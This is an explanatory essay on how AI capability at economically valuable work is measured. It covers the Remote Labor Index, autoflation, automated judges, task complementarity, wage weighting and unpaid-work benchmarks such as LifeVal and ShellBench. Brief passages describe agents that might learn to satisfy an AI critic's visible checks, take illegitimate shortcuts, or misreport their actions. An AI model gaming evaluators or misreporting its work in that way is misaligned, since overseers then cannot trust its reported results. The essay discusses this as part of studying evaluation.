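- Autoflation is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole bundle of projects when the cheapest adequate worker, human or AI, does each one.

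In symbols, if H is the professional's price for a project and A is the lowest cost at which any tested agent completes it,

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

If every agent fails a project, A is infinite and the professional keeps the job. (The paper also gives Elo ratings, which pick up improvement on projects that no agent can finish yet.)

The automation rate and dollars earned can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose the bundle contains three projects worth $2,000 in total:

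| Project | Professional's price | Agent A's cost | Agent B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $5 | Fails |
| Data dashboard | $200 | $5 | Fails |
| Product animation | $1,700 | Fails | $50 |

Agent A completes two of the three projects, for an automation rate of 67%, but earns $300, or 15% of the total pay. Agent B completes one, for an automation rate of 33%, and earns $1,700, or 85%. If "most" means more than half, A passes by number of projects and B passes by value.

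With only agent A, completing the bundle costs at least $5 + $5 + $1,700 = $1,710, so autoflation is 14.5%. With only agent B, it is 82.5%. With both, the bundle costs $60 and autoflation is 97%, although neither agent can do all the work. Autoflation therefore measures what a client could save by choosing among all the tested agents, and it can be high even when no single agent is general.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, uses "cost savings" instead of autoflation. This measure averages each agent's percentage saving across projects, so a cheap project counts as much as an expensive one. Agent A saves 95% on the logo, 97.5% on the dashboard and nothing on the animation, for an average of 64%. Agent B averages 32%, which reverses the two agents' ranking under autoflation.

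Automation rate and earnings also gave different rankings in the real results. At launch, Grok 4 had a higher automation rate than GPT-5 (2.1% versus 1.7%) but earned less ($858 versus $1,180). With so few successes, one or two projects could decide which model ranked higher on either measure.

### A sixteenfold rise

The best agent at launch in October 2025 was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%. It earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total. Many of the failures were crude, such as corrupt files, a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed between views. Scale AI concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation.

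The best score has since risen more than sixteenfold. The Center for AI Safety published the July 2026 result. A Dutch article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), gives the scores from the 10 November leaderboard.

| Results from | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
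| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had tested the model on only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to it.

The Center for AI Safety says the score is doubling every three months. That fits the year as a whole, but the latest jump comes from a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 was second in November with 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.8% and Fable 5.1 with 17.9%. Welingelichte Kringen also points out that a percentage cannot keep doubling. One more doubling would take the record to about 83%, and a second would put it above 100%.

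At 41.3%, Fable 5.2 still fails to complete most of the projects, but the automation rate alone doesn't show whether it did most of the work by value. About 228 projects have prices, and half of those cost $200 or less. If the 99 projects it completed were the cheapest, they would be worth at most $19,800, or 14% of the total. If they were the most expensive, they would be worth at least 73%. The $22,500 project alone makes up almost 16% of the total.

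### Better tools and bigger budgets

Agents were also given more time, software and money. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. They could spend up to $30 but used only $2.34 on average. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, plus a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client might, and the agent doing the project revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.

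The Center does not estimate separately how much each of these changes contributed. More time and software seem to have done little by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 already had both when it scored 3.75%. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 8.3% in the July setup, twice the score of Opus 4.6 in an earlier setup. The critic and the larger budget could account for much of that doubling. They are less likely to explain the next doubling, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, because both models had a critic and the same 24 hours. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but mainly because each token, the unit of text by which developers charge, cost more.

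The cause of the November result is less clear. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price per token than for Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.2 would have been able to do more work on the same budget. That may explain a little of the jump from 17.9% to 41.3%. The clean test would be to run an old model, such as Opus 4.6, under the latest conditions.

For the Charter's definition, it hardly matters whether the model or its tools improved, because freelancers use software too and a "system" can reasonably include software. But the distinction matters for extending the trend into 2027, since going from 1 hour to 24 probably helps much more than going from 24 to 47.

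Bigger budgets can also raise the automation rate without saving anyone money. If an agent spends $150 on a logo that a freelancer would make for $100, the project counts towards the automation rate but adds nothing to autoflation. At the median price of $200, an agent that spent the full $150 would save the client only $50, or 25%, not counting the client's time checking the work.

### Judging the work

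Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time at launch, far more often than GDPval's graders did. But because nearly all the work failed, evaluators could agree about this often by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

Their other checks are better evidence. The team re-examined every success, and two members regraded work from 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. But with a sample that small, by the paper's calculation, evaluators could still have wrongly rejected up to 5.8% of the work. If they wrongly rejected 5.8% of the work counted as Manus's failures, its true automation rate would have been about 8%.

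Evaluations took only 11 minutes on average, because the early agents made obvious mistakes. The researchers expected evaluators to need more time, and to disagree more, as the work improved. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge because it would be cheaper. The judge, itself an AI agent, opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until its combined acceptance rate for four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two new models.

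| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models well but would have greatly exaggerated their progress. From the four earlier agents to Opus 4.8, the acceptance rate rose about 2.5-fold when measured by people and about sixfold when measured by the judge.

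Center for AI Safety researchers attribute the errors to the judge's poor use of professional software. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. An evaluator would notice this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting it. The critic may also have contributed to the errors, because an agent that revises its work until another AI is satisfied might learn to fix only the faults that an AI judge can see.

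### Which projects got in

Evaluators had to be able to judge each project on the spot in a web browser, by looking or listening. Brand and Burnham say this is why the suite leans towards multimedia. It leaves out much ordinary computer work, such as back-end programming, whose results are not visible on a page, and search-engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. It also excludes projects that require teamwork or talking to the client and, for privacy reasons, most legal work.

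The team left out content writing and related categories partly because AI could already do many of the projects. Excluding them lowers the automation rate and makes it a poor estimate of the share of freelance work that AI can do, though the exclusion is sensible if the aim is to track progress. If three writing categories had supplied ten projects each and Manus had completed them all, its launch score would have been 36 out of 270, or 13%, instead of 2.5%.

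Mazeika and colleagues argue that their suite is closer to real freelance work than earlier tests are. The evidence on length is fairly good, since projects in the suite take about as long on average as 275 completed jobs from a random sample of Upwork freelancers. The evidence on variety is weaker. The team classified the names of Upwork's categories to show that most freelance work is neither software nor research and writing, but this method counts every category equally, however many jobs it contains. The team acknowledges that a count of actual jobs would lean more towards software.

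The suite also includes only projects that a professional completed successfully. Real clients sometimes get poor work or none at all, but the suite excludes those projects, so the professional's success rate is 100% by construction. A second freelancer given the same brief might well fail to match the first. An automation rate below 100% could therefore be as good as a typical freelancer's rate, which is unknown because the index has no scores for second freelancers.

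A fixed set of projects makes scores comparable over time, but it may gradually stop resembling what clients buy. Most of the projects with known dates were under five years old when the index launched, but OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows.

Freelance platforms are a small part of remote work. An accountant who works from home for one firm would not post the month's accounts on Upwork, and the index does not measure how well an agent would do them. Results on other remote work can be quite different. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee.

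## Why doing the tasks may not amount to doing the job

A wage-weighted score adds up results task by task, so a machine that passes 60% of the work by value scores 60%. That is reasonable if somebody could use each finished task without the others. Freelance projects come close to this because a client bought each one separately, but tasks within an occupation usually have no separate buyer. If a building inspector visits the wrong building, the report is useless however well it is written, yet a test that scored the site visit and the writing separately would still give credit for the writing.

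GDPval's dollar values don't solve this problem, because they measure what a task costs an employer, not what it would be worth if the rest of the job went undone.

### When one failure spoils the rest

Economists call tasks complementary when doing one well raises the value of doing the others well. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, is a strong version of this idea. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, as the chances of success did in the earlier example of a 20-step job. There, a system that got each step right 95% of the time finished the job only about 36% of the time.

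A system with that record would score 95% on a test of the separate steps. A system that always did 19 of the steps correctly and always failed at the last would get the same score, although it would never finish a job. A system that botched every step of one job in 20 and did the other 19 jobs perfectly would also score 95%, and it would finish 95% of its jobs. Nobody can tell these systems apart from the average alone.

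How much improving one step helps also depends on how reliable the other steps are. Raising one step's success rate from 95% to 100% increases the completion rate by about 2 percentage points if the other 19 steps each succeed 95% of the time, and by 5 points if they never fail. The average success rate across the steps would rise by the same amount in both cases.

Suppose the developers, clerks and aides in the three-occupation example all work for one home-care service. A visit is complete only if the scheduling software works, the paperwork is right and the care is good. If the machine does all three jobs alone, and its success in each is independent of the others, it completes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 7%, of visits. Its wage-weighted score is still 60%, because neither the wages nor its results in each occupation have changed.

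The same arithmetic can make completion rates rise surprisingly fast. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index judge whole projects, so a serious mistake at any step already counts against the agent. The best automation rate has risen from 2.5% to 41.3%. If every project had 20 independent steps, that would require the success rate per step to rise from about 83% to 96%. At 99% per step, agents would complete 82% of the projects. A system with a low completion rate can therefore be fairly close to doing the work reliably.

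### How much "most tasks" leaves undone

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a related idea to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links", a notion they credit partly to Kremer. In its simplest form, their model is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines supplied infinite amounts of every task except one, output would equal the amount of that one task.

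Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. They base this partly on estimates of how easily machines replace labour, which they treat as an upper limit for σ. These estimates mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They also cite the share of US business income that pays for computers, which has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other tasks, that share would probably have grown.

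The model shows what a threshold such as "most tasks" would mean for output. Suppose all tasks are equally important, workers are initially spread evenly across them, and machines then supply unlimited amounts of a share m of the tasks. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − m))^(1/(1 − σ)). If they stay idle, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ).

| Share of tasks machines do | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
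|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Automating half of all tasks would make the economy much richer, but 50% is not a special threshold. If workers can move, going from 50% to 90% multiplies output by another 10, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by another 27. The figures in the right-hand column are optimistic because they hold only if a displaced clerk can do any remaining work, including nursing.

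Jones and Tonetti add feedback to the model, so that automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These figures are preliminary, and they rely on a history of automation that the economists built by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industries had automated, a step they call "heroic".

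Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes his timing. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, largely because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does. Automating nearly everything early would bring the large gains sooner, but "most tasks" would still be a poor marker of when those gains arrive.

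### What workers do with the time they save

Automating part of a job changes how people do the rest. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, where output is the product of the quality of each task. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others.

Suppose an analyst has 40 hours to write a report in four parts. The quality of each part is the number of hours spent on it divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1, and the quality of the report is the product of the four. Ten hours on each part gives each a quality of 0.5 and the report a quality of 0.06. If a machine writes one part with a quality of only 0.3, the analyst can spend more than 13 hours on each of the other three, which raises their quality to 0.67 and the report's to 0.09.

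The machine does the part it took over less well than the analyst did, but the report is better, and the employer should want to use the machine. If a test compared only their work on that part, the machine would score lower. So employers might use AI widely before it outperforms people at anything, and the analyst would still have a job.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks are complementary, because the scores average over tasks. A forecaster would do better to look for bottlenecks, the tasks that hold back the rest. Partial automation can even make these tasks more valuable and raise workers' incomes. Employers may also have to automate several tasks together before automation pays, so adoption can come in jumps even while machines improve smoothly.

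*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines how the telephone company AT&T replaced operators with automatic switching. Connecting calls interacted with many other parts of the business, so automating it involved more than handing a single task to a machine. Even after AT&T began to automate, switching machines were profitable only in larger markets, and they spread as the technology improved or service areas grew.

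### What test suites leave out of the job

If a few tasks hold back the rest, a test that leaves out those tasks can greatly overstate how much of a job a system can do. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work from GDPval if it required extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. These exclusions make sense for a test that outsiders have to be able to run and grade. But much of an account manager's job is finding out what a client wants, and GDPval's tasks begin after somebody has done that and written down what the client wants.

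Brand and Burnham make a similar criticism of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. People at work usually discuss goals and drafts with others, but a system taking any of these three tests cannot. The tasks are also separate from any company's policies, processes or strategy, and the data may be simpler than usual because the test-makers have removed confidential details.

The criticism applies more to some benchmarks than to others. Freelancers often know little about a client's business, so the self-contained briefs in the Remote Labor Index are fairly realistic. APEX-Agents deliberately includes duplicate files and half-finished projects, though Brand and Burnham can't say how closely this resembles a real office. GDPval has neither the freelance setting nor the deliberate clutter.

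Brand and Burnham expect that AI that did very well on these tests would still change professional work considerably. They compare this to the effect of coding agents on programmers, who now delegate more of the code-writing and spend more time planning and checking. On this view, a high score indicates that a professional can delegate many tasks to AI, not that an employer can do without the professional. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, made the same distinction in June 2026. According to ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026), a Portuguese report of his remarks, he said that the newest models matched or beat people on about 80% of GDPval's tasks, but that these were selected tasks and not whole professions.

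Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the clear instructions help. They rewrote GDPval's prompts to be 42% as long on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Professionals graded GPT-5's work on the shorter versions. GPT-5 did worse than with the full prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

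This is direct evidence that GDPval scores depend partly on work somebody did before the model started. It is weaker evidence that people cope with vague requests better than models do. Patwardhan and colleagues report giving the shorter prompts only to GPT-5, and a professional from outside the firm might have struggled with them too. A person could also have asked what the client meant, which the test did not allow the model to do. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well be better at filling in what a prompt leaves out.

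### People make mistakes too

The O-ring calculation assumes that nobody catches an error before it spoils the job, but in offices colleagues check figures, editors correct drafts and clients send work back. An employee can therefore be useful without being flawless. If a checker caught four fifths of the mistakes at each of the 20 steps, success per step would rise from 95% to 99%, and the job would succeed 82% of the time instead of 36%. It would be unfair to require a machine to work without the checking that people routinely get.

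How much checking helps depends on who does it. If the machine or another copy of it checks the work, it may miss the very errors the machine made. If a person checks the work, the employer still has to pay for their time.

Patwardhan and colleagues' cost figures show how much time that can be. Besides the case where a professional tries the model once and then takes over, they consider one where the professional keeps asking for new attempts until the work is good enough. The expected cost is then

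(M + R) / w

where, as before, M is the model's fee, R is the cost of a review and w is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For GPT-5 this comes to ($0.76 + $86) / 0.39, or about $222 per task, compared with $361 for a professional working alone. An unreliable worker can therefore save money as long as somebody can tell good work from bad. With GPT-4o, which succeeded only 12.5% of the time, retrying would cost almost twice as much as the professional.

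GPT-5 would need 2.6 attempts on average, each taking 109 minutes to review, so the professional would spend about 4 hours 40 minutes reviewing its work instead of 6 hours 44 minutes doing the task. GPT-5 would get full marks on a test of its final output, even though a person had spent more than half a working day reviewing its attempts. The estimate may be too high, since, as the paper notes, a reviewer could tell the model what to fix and would get faster with practice. It may also be too low, because it assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, and trying again would be useless if GPT-5 failed at the same tasks every time.

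OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. OpenAI was assessing its own agents, but the estimates suggest that agents are rapidly getting better at work that nobody designed as a test.

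Agents still fail at some kinds of task much more often than others. In one breakdown, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the software that serves models to users. These rates average 46%, but a project that needed one task of each kind would succeed only about 7% of the time without help, if the chances were independent. That fits OpenAI's description of people as a core part of the research process, even though agents now do much of the work.

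### Whether scores predict use

If task scores were a good guide to how useful AI is at work, people should use a model more in fields where its scores have improved more. OpenAI tested this in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a study of its business customers published in December. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models grew 3.5-fold per active user between April and November, while all requests grew 1.4-fold. The growth in requests to the most capable models came mostly from people switching to them from weaker ones.

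The researchers, Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, then compared 19 kinds of department. The share of requests going to the strongest models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34. In a simple linear model, gains on the benchmark account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. Mokski and Sarkar conclude that benchmarks may help forecast usage but leave out other things that influence it.

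OpenAI also has an interest in the result. It created the benchmark, sells the models and studied its own customers, and ECO reported in June that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a perfect correlation would involve the number of requests rather than the amount of finished work. Someone who sends five prompts to repair a spreadsheet adds more to the count than someone who repairs it with one.

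A study by the payments company Ramp, cited in Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse*, found that the strongest models' share of AI spending fell from 53% to 45% during August 2026. The article suggests that cheaper models had become good enough for many purposes. The share had gone up and down before, and the study doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, which cover requests from one company's customers over a longer period. But if a cheaper model already does what a business needs, a higher score by the strongest model may not change what the business buys.

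*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers with no AI product to sell. It used a nationally representative US survey to measure which workers use generative AI and for which tasks. Exposure scores explained some of the variation in use across occupations and tasks, but far from all of it. In most occupations and tasks where people used AI, fewer than half of the workers did. Since workers within each occupation or task do very similar work, differences in what AI can do are unlikely to explain why some use it and others don't.

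## What a wage measures and what it leaves out

In the three-occupation example, an hour of a developer's work counts four times as much as an hour of an aide's because an employer pays four times as much for it. Pay would justify that weighting if it showed how much the work is worth, but at best a wage measures worth in one sense, which is what people would lose if they had one hour less of the work. It doesn't measure what they would lose if they had none of it.

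### Water, diamonds and care visits

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that water is extremely useful but buys hardly anything, while a diamond has little use but buys a great deal. The usual explanation, from marginalist economists of the 1870s such as William Stanley Jevons and Carl Menger, is that a price reflects the value of one more unit. Most people already have enough water to drink, so they might use another litre only to water a plant, whereas diamonds are so scarce that one more is still worth a lot to somebody. Diamonds therefore have the higher price, even though all the water in the world is worth far more than all the diamonds.

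The same is true of work. A client might value the first hour of care each day at $100, because they could not get out of bed without it, and each further hour at less.

| Hour of care | Worth to the client | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $100 |
| Second | $50 | $150 |
| Third | $25 | $175 |
| Fourth | $15 | $190 |
| Fifth | $8 | $198 |

If aides charge $15 an hour, the client buys four hours and pays $60 for care worth $190. The remaining $130 is consumer surplus, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* defines as the difference between the most a person would pay and what they actually pay. The wage matches the value of the fourth hour, so valuing the care by the wage bill treats all four hours as if each were worth only $15.

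Now suppose that aides become scarce and charge $50 an hour. The client buys two hours and pays $100 for care worth $150. The aides' wage bill has risen by two thirds, although the total value of their work has fallen. If all clients responded this way, the three-occupation example would have 20 aides with a wage bill of $1,000 an hour. The machine's score would fall from 60% to about 51%, because the shortage would give care more weight in the score even though people were getting less of it.

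Most users pay little or nothing for AI chatbots, so sales figures miss most of the benefit. Researchers can estimate the total value with surveys, but the results are shaky. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked representative samples of US adults whether they would give up chatbots for a month in return for a payment. The average value was $124.50 a month in March 2026, which implies a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year for 115 million adult users. The median was only $11.40. If every user had valued chatbots at the median, the total would have been under $16 billion, so most of the estimate comes from a minority who said they would need a lot of money to give them up.

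Even with perfect surveys, total values would make poor weights because they can add up to more than the value of output. In the home-care service described earlier, a visit requires scheduling, paperwork and care. Without any one of these there would be no visits, so each is worth as much as the whole service, and together they are worth three times what the service produces. Wages avoid this problem. In the standard model of a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, if employers pay for all labour and equipment at the value the last unit adds, the payments add up exactly to the value of output. This helps anyone who needs weights that sum to 1. But the value the last unit adds is a guide only to small changes, and a machine that could do most of the work in an economy would be a large change.

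A wage bill doesn't measure difficulty either, since it also depends on how many people do the work. The developers, clerks and aides have equal wage bills, but that doesn't make their jobs equally hard. In the United States, home health and personal care aides have a wage bill more than half as large as software developers' because there are so many of them.

### What sets a competitive wage

Licensing laws, bargaining power and discrimination all affect wages. But even in a perfectly competitive labor market, much of what determines pay would be unrelated to how capable a machine must be to do the work.

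An employer gains from hiring another developer as long as the developer adds more to revenue than the job pays. If an extra developer brings in $60 an hour, the employer will pay up to $60. If customers then lose interest in the product and the extra revenue drops to $40, the employer will cut pay or jobs, even though the code is still as hard to write. The value of the extra output therefore strongly affects how much money a machine could make but has almost no bearing on what it can do.

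Useful work can pay little if many people can do it. If everyone could write software, competition for jobs would push developers' pay down towards what clerks earn. Scarcity has some bearing on capability, because a machine that does something few people can do has surpassed most people at it. But scarcity depends on what people find hard, which may be easy for machines. Nearly everyone can climb stairs or recognise a friend's face, so employers pay nothing extra for these abilities, however hard it was to build a machine with them.

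Training also raises pay, because people would not spend years learning a job unless they expected to earn back what they gave up. Suppose someone can start work as a clerk now for $30 an hour, or train without pay for four years and then work as a developer. Both careers end 44 years from now. At an interest rate of 5%, and ignoring tuition, the developer's job has to pay about $37.50 an hour to be worth as much. Training therefore explains about $7.50 of the $30 difference in hourly pay between developers and clerks, and something else, such as scarce talent, has to explain the rest.

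Long training is some evidence that a job requires a lot of knowledge, which a machine would need too. But the extra pay for that training compensates each worker separately. Ten developers who each train for four years give up a total of 40 years of earnings, whereas a company can train one machine and copy it. How long a person takes to learn a job is also a poor guide to how long it takes to train a machine to do it.

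Extra pay for danger or unpleasantness has no bearing on capability. Smith noted that the public executioner, whose job he called the most detestable, earned more for the amount of work he did than any common tradesman. Suppose an epidemic makes care work dangerous and aides will only do it for an extra $12 an hour. Their wage bill rises from $600 to $1,080, and the machine's score falls to 49.5%, so it no longer does "most" of the work, even though it is exactly as good at care as before and the disease poses no danger to it.

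Testers can't easily remove the extra pay for dangerous or unpleasant work from the weights. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways, so economists struggle to tell how much of the pay is for the danger. And many unpleasant jobs pay badly, because the people who do them have few other options.

### Work without a wage

A parent who looks after a child at home does much the same work as a paid nanny, but that work has zero weight in a wage-weighted score. To decide what counts as unpaid work, statisticians usually ask whether a household could hire someone else to do the activity, which is true of cooking a meal but not of eating it. They then estimate the hours from time-use surveys, in which people keep a diary of their day.

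The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated in 2012 that counting unpaid household production would have raised GDP by 26% in 2010 and by 39% in 1965, when fewer women had paid jobs. The UK's Office for National Statistics valued unpaid household services in 2016 at £1.24 trillion, about 63% of GDP. Much of the gap between the US and UK figures probably comes from the methods. The American statisticians valued the hours people spent on this work at domestic workers' wages, while the British statisticians mostly valued what households produced at what it would cost to buy.

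Suppose the three-occupation economy also has 40 unpaid carers who look after their own relatives. Their work is worth $15 an hour, the wage of a paid aide, and the machine can do a tenth of it.

| | Value per hour | Machine's success | Value of the work it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | $600 | 0.9 | $540 |
| Clerks | $600 | 0.8 | $480 |
| Care aides | $600 | 0.1 | $60 |
| Unpaid carers | $600 | 0.1 | $60 |
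| Total | $2,400 | | $1,140 |

The score falls from 60% to 47.5% ($1,140 / $2,400), which is no longer "most". Going by the official estimates, this example does not seem to exaggerate unpaid work. The example adds unpaid work worth a third of the wage bill. Wages are less than half of US GDP, so household production worth 26% of GDP would probably add more than a third.

The same fall would occur under an unchanged definition if each carer were paid $15 an hour to look after a neighbour's relative instead of looking after their own for nothing. It would occur even though the machine was just as capable as before and the carers were no richer. A wage-weighted measure changes in the same way when households start paying for work they used to do themselves, as many did after 1965.

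The result also depends on the price assigned to an unpaid hour. The machine passes if that price is below $11.25 and fails if it is above. Another way to set the price is by what carers could have earned in a paid job. If they could have earned the average wage in this economy, about $25.71, the score would be 42%. But this method values an hour of care at $60 when a developer stays home with a parent and at $15 when an aide does, even if the parents get identical care. The cost of hiring a replacement is the more sensible price for measuring what machines can do.

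The Charter's wording leaves open whether unpaid work counts. The phrase is "economically valuable", not "paid", and care that a family would otherwise have to buy is economically valuable in the ordinary sense. The restriction to paid work comes mostly from the people who turned the phrase into a measurement.

### LifeVal

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief economist, Chatterji, said that AI would help millions of people in ways that traditional economic statistics miss, and that he wanted to measure unpaid domestic labour. *OpenAI Says AI Will Help Handle Household Chores* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relayed his remarks from the *Financial Times*, also mentioned criticism that his department publishes selective research favourable to OpenAI's products.

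OpenAI's *LifeVal*, released on 2 November 2026, tests AI on everyday tasks such as finding childcare, managing money and dealing with government paperwork. It started from American and international surveys of how people spend their time, rather than from the industries that contribute most to GDP, as GDPval did. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, AI could not help with some of the most common activities, such as sleeping and eating. OpenAI therefore asked about 4,000 people what they would want from an AI assistant. About 100 users wrote the tasks, supplied the personal background a model would need and drew up the grading criteria. They had to show that they knew what a good answer looked like. For example, someone proposing a financial planning task was supposed to have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

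凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026) describes a paper for which OpenAI selected 148 tasks partly by asking people how much they would pay for help. In one task, the user wants three candidates for a full-time nanny who doesn't smoke, knows first aid and charges $25 to $30 an hour. The model can look through the user's past conversations with ChatGPT, browse websites and fill in forms. Two graders based on GPT-5.6 then assess the result. One checks the model's report against what it actually did, and the other gives a score of zero if the model took an illegitimate shortcut.

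ETV Bharat called LifeVal a new standard for AGI in the headline of *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026), but in the announcement it quoted, OpenAI said only that AGI "should help people with the everyday tasks that matter most to them".

According to 凤凰网, US consumers would pay $1.7 trillion a year for a perfect assistant that did these tasks. That is about a sixth of the US wage total implied by the Iceberg Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on LifeVal, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, so including this kind of work would raise a machine's overall score. Suppose we add household administration to the three-occupation example, value it at a sixth of the wage bill, or $300 an hour, and set the machine's success at it to 0.8.

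| Work counted | Score |
|---|---|
| Paid work only | 60% |
| Paid work and unpaid care | 47.5% |
| Paid work and household administration | 63% |
| All of these | 51% |

Whether unpaid work raises or lowers the score depends on which unpaid tasks the testers include. LifeVal includes choosing a kindergarten but not dressing a child, although dressing, feeding and cleaning make up a large part of the work households do.

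The $1.7 trillion is also the most that people say they would pay, like the $190 in the care example, so it isn't comparable with wages, which correspond to the $60 that the client actually paid. In a competitive market for assistants, people would probably pay much less than they say. Their answers also depend on what they can afford. 凤凰网 reports that the paper discusses low-income families who miss out on benefits because of complicated paperwork. These families can offer the least for help with forms, even though they may need it more than anyone.

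The 80% score has its own weaknesses. It is probably the share of grading criteria met rather than the share of tasks completed, since OpenAI reports figures such as 93.1% for a single kindergarten search. OpenAI spent a year using LifeVal to improve its models as well as to measure them, and it used one of its own models to grade them. IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* points out that outsiders don't have the full set of tasks, the grading code or the margins of error. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers removed background information that users had supplied for the task. This resembles GPT-5's trouble with shortened prompts on GDPval and suggests that the models are still poor at finding the relevant detail in a user's history.

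Agents did worse on ShellBench, an independent test built by a group including researchers from Hugging Face and the University of California, Berkeley. It gives them personal tasks in a simulated environment with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that GPT-6 Astra did best but succeeded on all three attempts at fewer than half the tasks. In one task, agents failed to allow for collecting a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time.

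The difference from LifeVal may come largely from the choice of tasks and the scoring. ShellBench also did not test the agents in the companies' own consumer products, where they might do better. But requiring consistency is reasonable for household work, where there is often no supervisor to catch mistakes. An assistant that orders the groceries correctly four days a week but forgets the child on the fifth is less than 80% as useful as a reliable one.

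### Harmful work, and the case for a public boundary

Employers pay for some work that makes society worse off. Their willingness to pay shows only that the work benefits them. Official wage statistics exclude burglary, but they can include the wages of a call-centre worker whose employer sells worthless insurance. Some workers' efforts also largely cancel out, as when two companies each hire an advertising agency to win customers from the other.

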